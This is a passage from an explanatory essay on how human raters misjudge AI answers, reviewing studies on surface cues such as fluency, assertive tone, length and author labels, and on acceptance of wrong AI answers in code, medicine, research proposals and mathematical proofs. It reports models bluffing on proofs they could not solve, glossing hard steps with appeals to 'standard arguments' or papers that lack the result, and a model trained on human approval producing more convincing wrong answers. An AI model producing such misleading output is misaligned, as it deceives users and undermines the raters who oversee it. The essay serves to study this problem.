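| Literal: credit only if the words themselves give the answer in the key | 0 | 90 |
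| Reading first: the rater writes down yes, no or no answer before seeing the key | 60 if read as yes, 0 if read as no answer | 90 |

The charitable rule ranks the model that showed no knowledge above the one that showed a lot. If raters apply it when they compare answers, they also introduce a preference for vague text into the training data.

Under the third rule, a rater who takes "can help" as a yes gives the vague model 60 points. A model that always answered yes would score the same, so the score reflects how many of the questions have yes as the correct answer. Credit is still some evidence of knowledge, because a model that can tell the cases apart would get it every time, while the vague model gets it 60% of the time. The vague model would get credit on ten randomly chosen questions in a row with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so such a run would favour real knowledge over the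 vague reply by about 165 to 1. Under the charitable rule, both models get credit every time, so no number of credits would help distinguish them.

The literal rule protects best against empty answers, but it can underrate good ones. If the user hasn't described the table or the query, an expert might also answer "it depends." An index usually helps when a query needs a few rows from a large table, and often doesn't when it needs most of them, because the database then has to read nearly everything. A reply that named those conditions would contain two predictions a rater could test, and would earn full credit under a fair key. The original reply names no conditions, so it contains no prediction. Charity isn't always a mistake either. The First Proof referees who had to decide what "admissible" meant could check their reading against the problem statement and the rest of a long proof, which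 a rater can't do with a one-line answer. A wrong guess would probably have shown up somewhere.

Raters who write down what they think a reply means before grading it can still misinterpret it. Two raters may interpret the same reply differently, but their notes will show the disagreement, whereas under the charitable rule both would have marked the reply correct.

### When the question is vague

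The index question was hard to mark partly because the user had left things out. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied how common this is and how it affects ratings. They had GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to compare models, including Chatbot Arena. Each prompt could get more than one label. GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, and 18% as missing information needed for an answer. It labelled only 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several distinct meanings, like "What is a transformer?"

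A rater who judges answers to "Is coffee good for you?" has to imagine who is asking. An answer that praises coffee's antioxidants might satisfy a healthy student but be unacceptable to someone with high blood pressure. Malaviya and colleagues added the missing context through follow-up questions and answers, such as whether the user has hypertension. Models wrote both, and human checkers judged about 76% of the questions important. Raters then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions: with no context, with context shown only to the raters, and with context also given to the models. Three people judged each of 100 prompts for every pair and condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

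The table shows the percentage of prompts on which most human raters preferred each model, with the first-named model's figure first. The rest were ties.

| Pair | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |

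Two of the three rankings reversed when both the human raters and the models had the context. When only the raters had it and the answers stayed the same (middle column), no ranking reversed, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9. The reversals may therefore mainly show which models adapt better to a user's needs, rather than that raters had first imagined the wrong user. With at most 100 prompts behind each figure, some of the smaller gaps could also be chance.

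AI models acting as raters reacted more strongly to context than people did. Adding context to the same answers reversed their ranking of all three pairs, though they had rated Claude and Llama almost equally without it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the automated raters magnify small differences because they check explicitly whether each answer meets the stated needs, while people more often call a tie when both answers are good enough.

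Context also made human raters agree more often. The share of judgements that matched the majority rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the pair and condition, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Context removes one source of disagreement because raters all imagine the same user. However, that user was invented, so the study can't show which verdict the person who asked the original question would have agreed with.

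The raters also explained their choices in writing. When given context, human and automated raters relied on style, tone, length and similar features 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and relied more often on whether the answer was relevant, correct and complete.

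## Which features of an answer make it seem correct

Raters who explain their choices often mention style, tone and length, as they did in the study of missing context. These explanations are a poor guide to what influenced them, because a feature can sway people without their noticing. Experiments that change one surface cue and test whether readers' verdicts also change are more informative. A surface cue is a feature, such as fluency, length or confident tone, that can vary while correctness stays the same.

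If a cue makes readers more willing to believe every answer, they accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. If it mostly raises belief in wrong answers, readers get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can detect a rise in belief but can't distinguish between these two effects.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy information feels to take in. *Illusory implications* (2025) explains that people tend to judge things more favourably when they are easy to think about. A statement is easier to process the second time people encounter it, and they then rate it as truer. According to *Is it all about the feeling?* (2021), researchers have replicated this "truth effect" more than 50 times since 1977.

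People can be more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. Readers judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as they would have by guessing. They judged the black statements true more often than that, whether or not the statements were true. A familiar statement might seem true because people half remember a reliable source for it, but ink colour gives them no such reason.

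Another psychologist, Unkelbach, replicated this result and then reversed it. He added a training phase in which the easily read statements tended to be false and the faint ones true, and afterwards people were more likely to judge faint statements true. Readers seem to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two go together, and they can learn the opposite.

The effect of fluency also has limits. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), pictures expected to make statements easier to process did not change how true people thought the statements were. Participants relied on whether the statement came from an expert or a layperson. Hard-to-read text is also not a dependable way to make people more careful. Antes and colleagues cite work in which awkward fonts led people to reconsider their first answers,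 but also later studies that cast doubt on how robust that benefit is.

Eloquent prose, unlike dark ink, may also suggest that the writer knows the subject. Communication scientists at Radboud University tested eloquence in chatbots in *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026). They independently varied how fluent the language was and whether the statements were false, and screened readers for their knowledge of *The Lord of the Rings* because prior knowledge affects whether a reader notices a false statement. The main result, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, was that users rated an eloquent system that shared incorrect information as highly as a curt one that answered correctly.

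The tie in ratings suggests that readers detected at least some of the errors. One chatbot was more eloquent but less accurate than the other. If eloquence had raised its ratings and errors had not lowered them, it would have been rated higher. Instead, readers took off about as much for the errors as they added for the eloquence.

### Assertive and complex wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive and how complex models' answers were. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. For each style, they added a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in long technical words, or as if talking to a child. A baseline version had no such instruction.

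When asked how to make sloe gin, one model answering in a cautious style said it didn't know much about the drink and suggested a recipe website or a knowledgeable friend. In an assertive style, the same model began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

Crowd workers checked 1,500 answers for various kinds of error. Because a change of style might also change the number of real errors, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their verdicts as gold labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

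| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple words | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex words | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The researchers reported errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while crowd workers reported them less than a third as often. Crowd workers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Crowd workers were also much less likely than the researchers to notice when an assertive answer misrepresented the request.

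Complex wording had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported, though the researchers had also expected it to impress people. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, a difference the crowd missed.

The checked sample has only about 60 answers per style, so chance could explain part of the apparent rise in real errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment measures correctness separately rather than holding it fixed. Its strongest evidence is the widening gap between the two groups of judges.

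Crowd workers were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for marking a pair of answers for errors, and this low pay suggests that many of them relied on the text alone, since looking up every claim in a product description takes much longer than noticing its confident tone.

Evaluators can underrate a sound answer because of an unrelated flaw, as well as overrate a faulty one because of its tone. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate, and the instructions asked raters to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as having more factual errors and more internal contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then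 affects their judgement of everything else.

### Length and stated confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and those probabilities can be fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Readers normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's probabilities with the confidence people form from its explanations. They illustrate the gap with an invented case in which a model gives its chosen answer, which is wrong, a probability of 0.46, and a reader, persuaded by the explanation, gives it 0.95.

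The researchers measured two differences between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A reader who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A reader who gives the right answers 95% and the wrong ones 85% can tell them apart but is far too confident about the wrong ones.

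In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions in fields such as science and the humanities, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, each in one of three lengths, for nine versions in all. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised readers' confidence, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Longer text probably can't raise confidence indefinitely, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

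Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of explanations to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that readers saw a hesitant explanation when the probability was low and a confident one when it was high. Both gaps narrowed. Readers did not need to learn anything about the subject for this to work, because they were already responding to expressions of confidence, and those expressions now reflected the model's probability. In the assertiveness experiment, by contrast, a hidden instruction produced the confident tone, which had no connection with the model's knowledge.

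The amount of overestimation depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the set included many questions on which model confidence was low. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its set, PaLM 2 on 50% and the GPT-4o version on 63%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they usually do would have been overconfident even before reading the answers. Most participants also lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely mainly on the explanation. These results describe readers who cannot check the answers, on questions that are hard for the model, which is where an accurate signal of doubt would help most.

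### A conversational manner

A chatbot can also sound friendly and responsive without expressing any particular confidence. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment on conversational style by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list, received an incorrect answer, and rated the chatbot's credibility. Some answers were more conversational than others.

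The more conversational version got higher credibility ratings, even for far-fetched claims such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A conversational manner seems to weaken that assumption, so it may raise credibility by removing a reason for doubt.

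The experiment also tested ways to restore some doubt. Participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button they had to press before continuing, an optional verification button, or nothing. Nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

People who press an optional button may have been suspicious already, so their lower trust could have come before the check. Everyone who saw the required button had to press it, so comparing that whole group with the people who had no button is the fairer test of whether checking lowers trust.

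A written warning did no better than the icon. In *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 508 people read information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly affect how much they trusted it. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so unlike a check on a particular claim, it doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

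Because every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, it can't show whether a chatty manner makes people worse at telling true from false. The same manner might also help people accept sound medical advice that they would otherwise have dismissed because it came from a machine. The effect may also depend on the kind of friendliness. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz, varied the chatbot's etiquette, and found the opposite effect, with politeness making users less susceptible to false answers. The results need not conflict, since politeness and chattiness are different manners and the two experiments used different tasks. But they are a reason not to treat "human-like tone" as a single cue with a single effect.

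### Who readers think wrote it

A label naming the author can change how people judge the same text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. In one, the writer reasoned that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants needed no specialist knowledge to judge such an argument, and they had read a short introduction to fallacies beforehand.

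Each participant saw the same label throughout, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A further group saw no label. In fact, humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance. The table gives the average ratings of the fallacious comments and of trust in the commenter, both from 1 to 5.

| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in commenter |
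|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Naming a human as the main author raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point compared with no label, while the AI label barely changed them. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings under every label. Readers were therefore much worse at telling good arguments from bad under the human label, where the gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 0.5 points, compared with about 1.4 without a label.

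Participants who saw either of the human-led labels finished in roughly 25 minutes rather than 28, which suggests that they read less critically. They were just as confident in their judgements. The effect on logic ratings persisted among participants who correctly recalled which label they had seen.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three AI models. The labels barely changed the models' ratings, but consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. The gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who saw no label distinguished the two kinds of comment better than all three models, while people who saw the human label did worse than all three. These comparisons depend on how each judge uses the scale, and newer models may do better.

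Most people who rate AI outputs know that an AI produced them, so the leniency that Nahar and colleagues found should not inflate ordinary chatbot ratings. It matters more when AI-written work goes out under a person's name, because a reviewer who believes a colleague wrote an argument may miss a flaw they would have caught in text labelled as AI output.

Other evidence suggests that an AI label does not make factual answers more credible. In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues found that 1,059 participants considered a scientist a more credible source than a chatbot. This preference can lead people to underrate a chatbot's correct answers. It is not universal, though. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which readers rated writing and news lower when AI was involved, and others in which people making decisions preferred to rely on an AI they thought more capable.

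### When a cue deserves trust

Some readers distrust answers that sound too confident. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people asked a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions, and it answered in a certain or uncertain style. Participants generally found the confident answers more credible, and they more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it answered confidently. But some grew sceptical when it sounded too sure, especially if it offered no support. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Others found it more honest when it admitted doubt.

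With 24 participants, the thesis can't show how common this reaction is, but it does show that an average can hide opposite responses, so a group's average rating may rise with assertiveness even when some members rate assertive answers lower. Participants could also see Google's top search result, and many trusted it more than the chatbot even when the two agreed. These participants were judging by source instead of tone, which may or may not be an improvement.

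A reader who distrusts every confident answer will reject good ones along with bad ones. Whether any cue deserves weight depends on how often it accompanies right answers compared with wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that are polished, and b the share of wrong answers that are polished. Then the chance that a polished answer is correct is

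a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose that 60% of answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has a 75% chance of being correct, so a reader reasonably treats polish as evidence of correctness. This may be roughly true of human writers, since people usually find it easier to write clearly about a subject they know. But if a model polishes everything it produces, a polished answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the same as any answer. A reader who still estimates 75% is too confident because they are applying a rule that worked for other authors.

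In *On trusting chatbots* (2024), the philosopher P.D. Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge to these strategies. If he is right, readers who overrate a fluent answer aren't necessarily lazy or gullible.

In the assertiveness experiment, the researchers found that assertive answers were wrong more often than cautious ones, and complex answers less often than simple ones. Crowd workers still tended to judge assertive answers as more correct, and they made almost no use of complexity. The researchers checked few answers, so neither relationship is firmly established, and a model left to choose its own tone might well sound surer when it is right. Still, the results count against the idea that people rely on cues because those cues track quality in the answers they are judging.

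The harm from relying on a useless cue also depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes all of its polished answers will be wrong only one time in twenty, even though polish doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. When the same reader asks about something the model does less well, more of the answers will be wrong, but they may be just as polished, so the reader gets no warning.

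Unkelbach's training experiment suggests that readers could adjust to this if they regularly found out which answers were wrong. A programmer who runs faulty code may discover the error within minutes, but a rater comparing pairs of product descriptions may never learn which ones were wrong.

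## How often people accept wrong answers, by field

Programmers can test an answer by running the code, so they should accept fewer wrong answers than people who can only read the text. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured how much this protects programmers. The researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers and other online resources, and found at least one error in 52% of them.

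Few of these errors were obvious. Only 2% of the coding errors were syntax errors, while 48% were logic errors. More than half of the wrong answers were based on a misunderstanding of the question. One user wrote that the file upload area of a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT suggested checking the path to the file, among other things, which would have been sensible advice for a different problem. The fix was to add an identifier to the upload field in the page's code.

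Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged ChatGPT's answers to eight of the questions, five of which it had got wrong. They saw each answer alongside a human one and could search the web and run code, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All twelve tested part of at least one answer, but they still failed to spot 39% of the wrong answers they judged.

Limited time probably explains much of this. Participants had 20 minutes and averaged about five questions, each with two answers, so they spent about two minutes on each answer. The researchers who set the gold labels spent 216 hours on 517 answers, or about 25 minutes each, although they were also marking wordiness and other qualities. Half of the participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it. The study had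 only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a real link.

As a group, the participants noticed the difference in quality. On average, they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. Seven participants said ChatGPT's thorough, easy-to-read explanations had persuaded them.

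Engineering students may do worse when they can't check an answer by running it. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates compare models' solutions to ten problems about digital circuits. On the first seven problems, no model matched the official solution, yet students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. To check such an answer, a student has to trace signals through a diagram step by step, and few people will do that when the solution already reads well.

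The 68% figure is shaky. An AI model, not a teacher, compared the answers with the official solutions, and the students knew which company's model they were reading. On two of the seven problems, the models designed circuits that worked as required but ignored the wiring instructions, so students who called those designs correct were at least partly right.

Programmers have grown warier since 2023, but they don't necessarily catch more errors. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 46% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% trusted it. GPT-3.5's error rate is also a poor guide to the coding agents of 2026, which make fewer mistakes and produce far more code to read.

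In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written reviews of published papers. Some reviews claimed that the papers' code had faults. In their comments, one scientist said they had confirmed such a claim by checking the code, another said a claim seemed correct but that they had not read all the code, and a third said they had asked a different AI tool to check. These individual comments don't show how common each approach is, but any of the three could have led to a verdict of "correct".

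### Medical answers

Patients usually can't test a medical answer the way a programmer can run code. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or not accurate. An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician rated it not accurate and at most two rated it maybe accurate. 56% of the answers were high accuracy and the rest were low. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

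In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions and their answers, without knowing who had written the answers, and said whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

If high accuracy counts as correct and low accuracy as wrong, these readers approved 95% of correct answers and 87% of wrong ones. Their approval was therefore almost worthless as a test of accuracy. High-accuracy answers made up 56% of all GPT-3's answers and would make up about 58% of the answers such readers approved.

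But "low accuracy" is a broader label than "wrong", since an answer could get that label with three maybes and a yes. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. Different physicians did the two sets of ratings, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters. If knowing the source did lower the grades, some of the low-accuracy answers were better than their label, and the 87% figure overstates how mistaken the lay readers were.

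The lay readers also rejected about a fifth of the doctors' answers, perhaps because they were harder to follow. Readers rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, against 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader could doubt several claims in the doctor's answer but almost none in GPT-3's.

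In a third experiment, the researchers told some readers that a doctor had written the answers. The label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones, so readers may have noticed more about the answers than their yes-or-no judgments showed. The readers were imagining themselves as the patient. Someone who actually had the symptoms might read more carefully, or might be more willing to believe good news.

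### Research proposals

When an expert reviews a research proposal, there is no correct answer yet to check it against. The same text could describe a method that works or one that fails, so the reviewer has to imagine the experiments to score it. One reviewer of an AI-written proposal called it a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough".

That comment comes from a pair of studies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write proposals and built an AI system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write others on the same topics. The system produced 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, discarded the many duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, so that neither side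 could gain from better prose. The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from the AI, judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished work, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after execution.

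| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, that difference was not significant. So the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it is still unclear whether the AI ideas were worse.

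Some of the points were lost because the first reviewers had taken parts of the proposals for granted. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" promised ratings from native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings nobody could tell whether the method worked. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but leaving out those six did not change the result. More often, the finished experiments exposed weaknesses that reviewers of the proposals had hardly mentioned, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or high computing costs.

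Si and colleagues stopped one further project because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the researcher assigned to it had to invent details of the method. A reviewer scoring that proposal would also have had to imagine those details, perhaps without noticing.

The later scores are still opinions, from different reviewers, about one attempt at each idea. Scores from before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly related in most cases, for both human and AI ideas, so experts are poor at predicting a project's outcome from its proposal. Their mistakes about AI ideas were mostly in one direction, which needs explaining. An AI system that generates thousands of proposals and keeps those that look best on paper may favour the qualities that disappear in execution, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also covered only prompting methods and a model from 2024.

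### Mathematical proofs

Unlike a proposal, a written proof gives a judge everything needed to assess it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. In four weeks, the judges graded 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for competition problems, or about 15 proofs a day each. They often had the official solution to refer to. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

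Only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and nearly all of those came from OpenAI's o3.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4%. If each judge errs with probability e, and their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − e)² + e²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. But the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from one judge overlooking an error, so the mistakes were mainly on wrong proofs. If all of them were, and f is the share of wrong proofs that a judge accepts, then 0.57 × 2f(1 − f) = 0.096, since 57% of the proofs were wrong. This gives a false positive rate f of about 9%, nearly twice the 5% that Dekoninck and colleagues report as the overall error rate. The rate would be higher if both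 judges tend to miss the same subtle errors, because two judges who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Even so, 9% is low, and other work suggests that experts grade this kind of mathematics consistently. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports expert grades for 840 solutions by 14 models. An automatic grader's average scores for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper also suggests that the automatic grader can catch details the experts miss. Graders can still make mistakes on particular proofs even when their averages agree closely.

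Research mathematics is harder to grade, partly because a new result has no official solution. The organisers of First Proof realised after the first round that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Howlett that a reader is tempted to think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Mathematicians check each other's work partly by knowing where people tend to go wrong, which is a poor guide to where AI goes wrong.

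Abouzaid and colleagues report that in the second round, AI systems tended to work through the routine steps of a proof in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the result. These proofs were misleading because careful detail is normally a sign that an author has done the work, and a reader who samples a few passages will mostly land on sound ones.

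The referees still caught many of these errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compiled a test set from their reports, with 24 distinct errors across 16 proofs, and often more than one referee had found the same error. But the list can contain only errors that somebody noticed. At this level the referees' verdict is itself the gold label, so no one can use it to calculate how many wrong proofs they accepted.

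### The studies side by side

| Study | Fault in the answers | Evaluators | Time | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Often misread the programming question | 12 programmers, 11 of them students | About 2 minutes an answer | 39% |
| Thota and colleagues | Circuit solution departs from the official one | 24 undergraduates | Not stated | 68% of judgements |
| Shekar and colleagues | Physicians doubted the medical advice | 96 lay people | Not stated | 87% |
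| Si and colleagues | Weakness appears only in execution | 79 NLP researchers | A week for 2 to 7 reviews | No rate; overall score of AI ideas later fell by 2.0 points |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gap or false step in a competition proof | 13 olympiad-level judges | About 15 proofs a day | About 9% (estimate) |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Research proof is vague at the hardest step | 30 specialists | Two-day meeting | No rate; referees set the gold label |

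The last column can't be used to rank fields, because the evaluators worked under different conditions. The olympiad judges had relevant training, clear grading rules and often a model solution. The lay readers of medical advice had nothing to check it against, and their task also had the loosest gold label. A pharmacist with a reference book might do as well on medical questions as the olympiad judges did on proofs, and a mathematician with two minutes per proof might do as badly as the programmers.

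Expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The NLP researchers were experts with a week to spend, but their scores for AI ideas still held up poorly because the information they needed did not exist yet. Unlike most of the other groups, the olympiad judges could check the answers using the material in front of them.

### When wrong answers become rare

In the studies that yield a firm acceptance rate, all the models were wrong in roughly half of cases. Current systems make fewer errors on the same kinds of question, but there are two reasons to think people will find the remaining errors harder to catch.

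One reason the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that readers accept, can rise as models improve is that better models stop making the obvious mistakes first. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong. Thirty of the errors are obvious, and a reader catches 90% of them. The other ten are subtle, and the reader catches 30%. The reader then accepts 3 obvious errors and 7 subtle ones, for a false positive rate of 25%. If the next model makes only the ten subtle errors, the same reader accepts 7 of the 10, and the rate rises to 70%.

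The reader in this invented example is better off with the second model, and no more careless than before. If they approve every correct answer, 14% of the answers they approve from the first model are wrong, compared with 7% from the second. A rising false positive rate therefore means that the reader is a less effective check on the model, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people believe more falsehoods.

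The other reason is the effort of checking. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematical papers a day, one of which contains an error. A mathematician who checked them all would spend nearly the whole day confirming correct work, and might miss the one error if it was subtle. After finding nothing wrong in 99 papers, a person has little reason to read the hundredth slowly. This scenario is hypothetical but plausible.

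There is little direct evidence on whether people accept more wrong answers as models improve. A proper test would change only the models and keep the readers and questions the same, but the proof-grading studies changed all three. Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same and found that people accepted more of the later version's wrong answers, but that version had been trained on human approval and had not become more capable. The First Proof organisers, who know the subject, reported trouble with vetting but did not give a measured rate.

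Referees still find errors even though the systems have improved. In June 2026 the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, referees passed nine solutions by ProofCouncil, seven by GPT-6 Astra, four by a third system, three by a fourth, and none by a fifth. The problems and the scoring changed between the two rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining them into one success rate.

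The scoring changed because of the burden on readers. A wrong proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero for correctness, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank than by bluffing. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. In the 2025 corpus, models had admitted failure in fewer than 7% of the proofs they got wrong. Each blank page gives referees one fewer plausible argument to check, and machine-checked proofs could spare them much of the remaining work.

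## How rating errors enter preference data and leaderboards

Developers pool thousands of chatbot users' choices between pairs of replies to rank models and to train reward models, so a user who prefers the worse reply can affect more than that one comparison. Pooling cancels out some of these mistakes but preserves others.

### From choices to scores

Developers commonly turn preference data into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score s and assumes that

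P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

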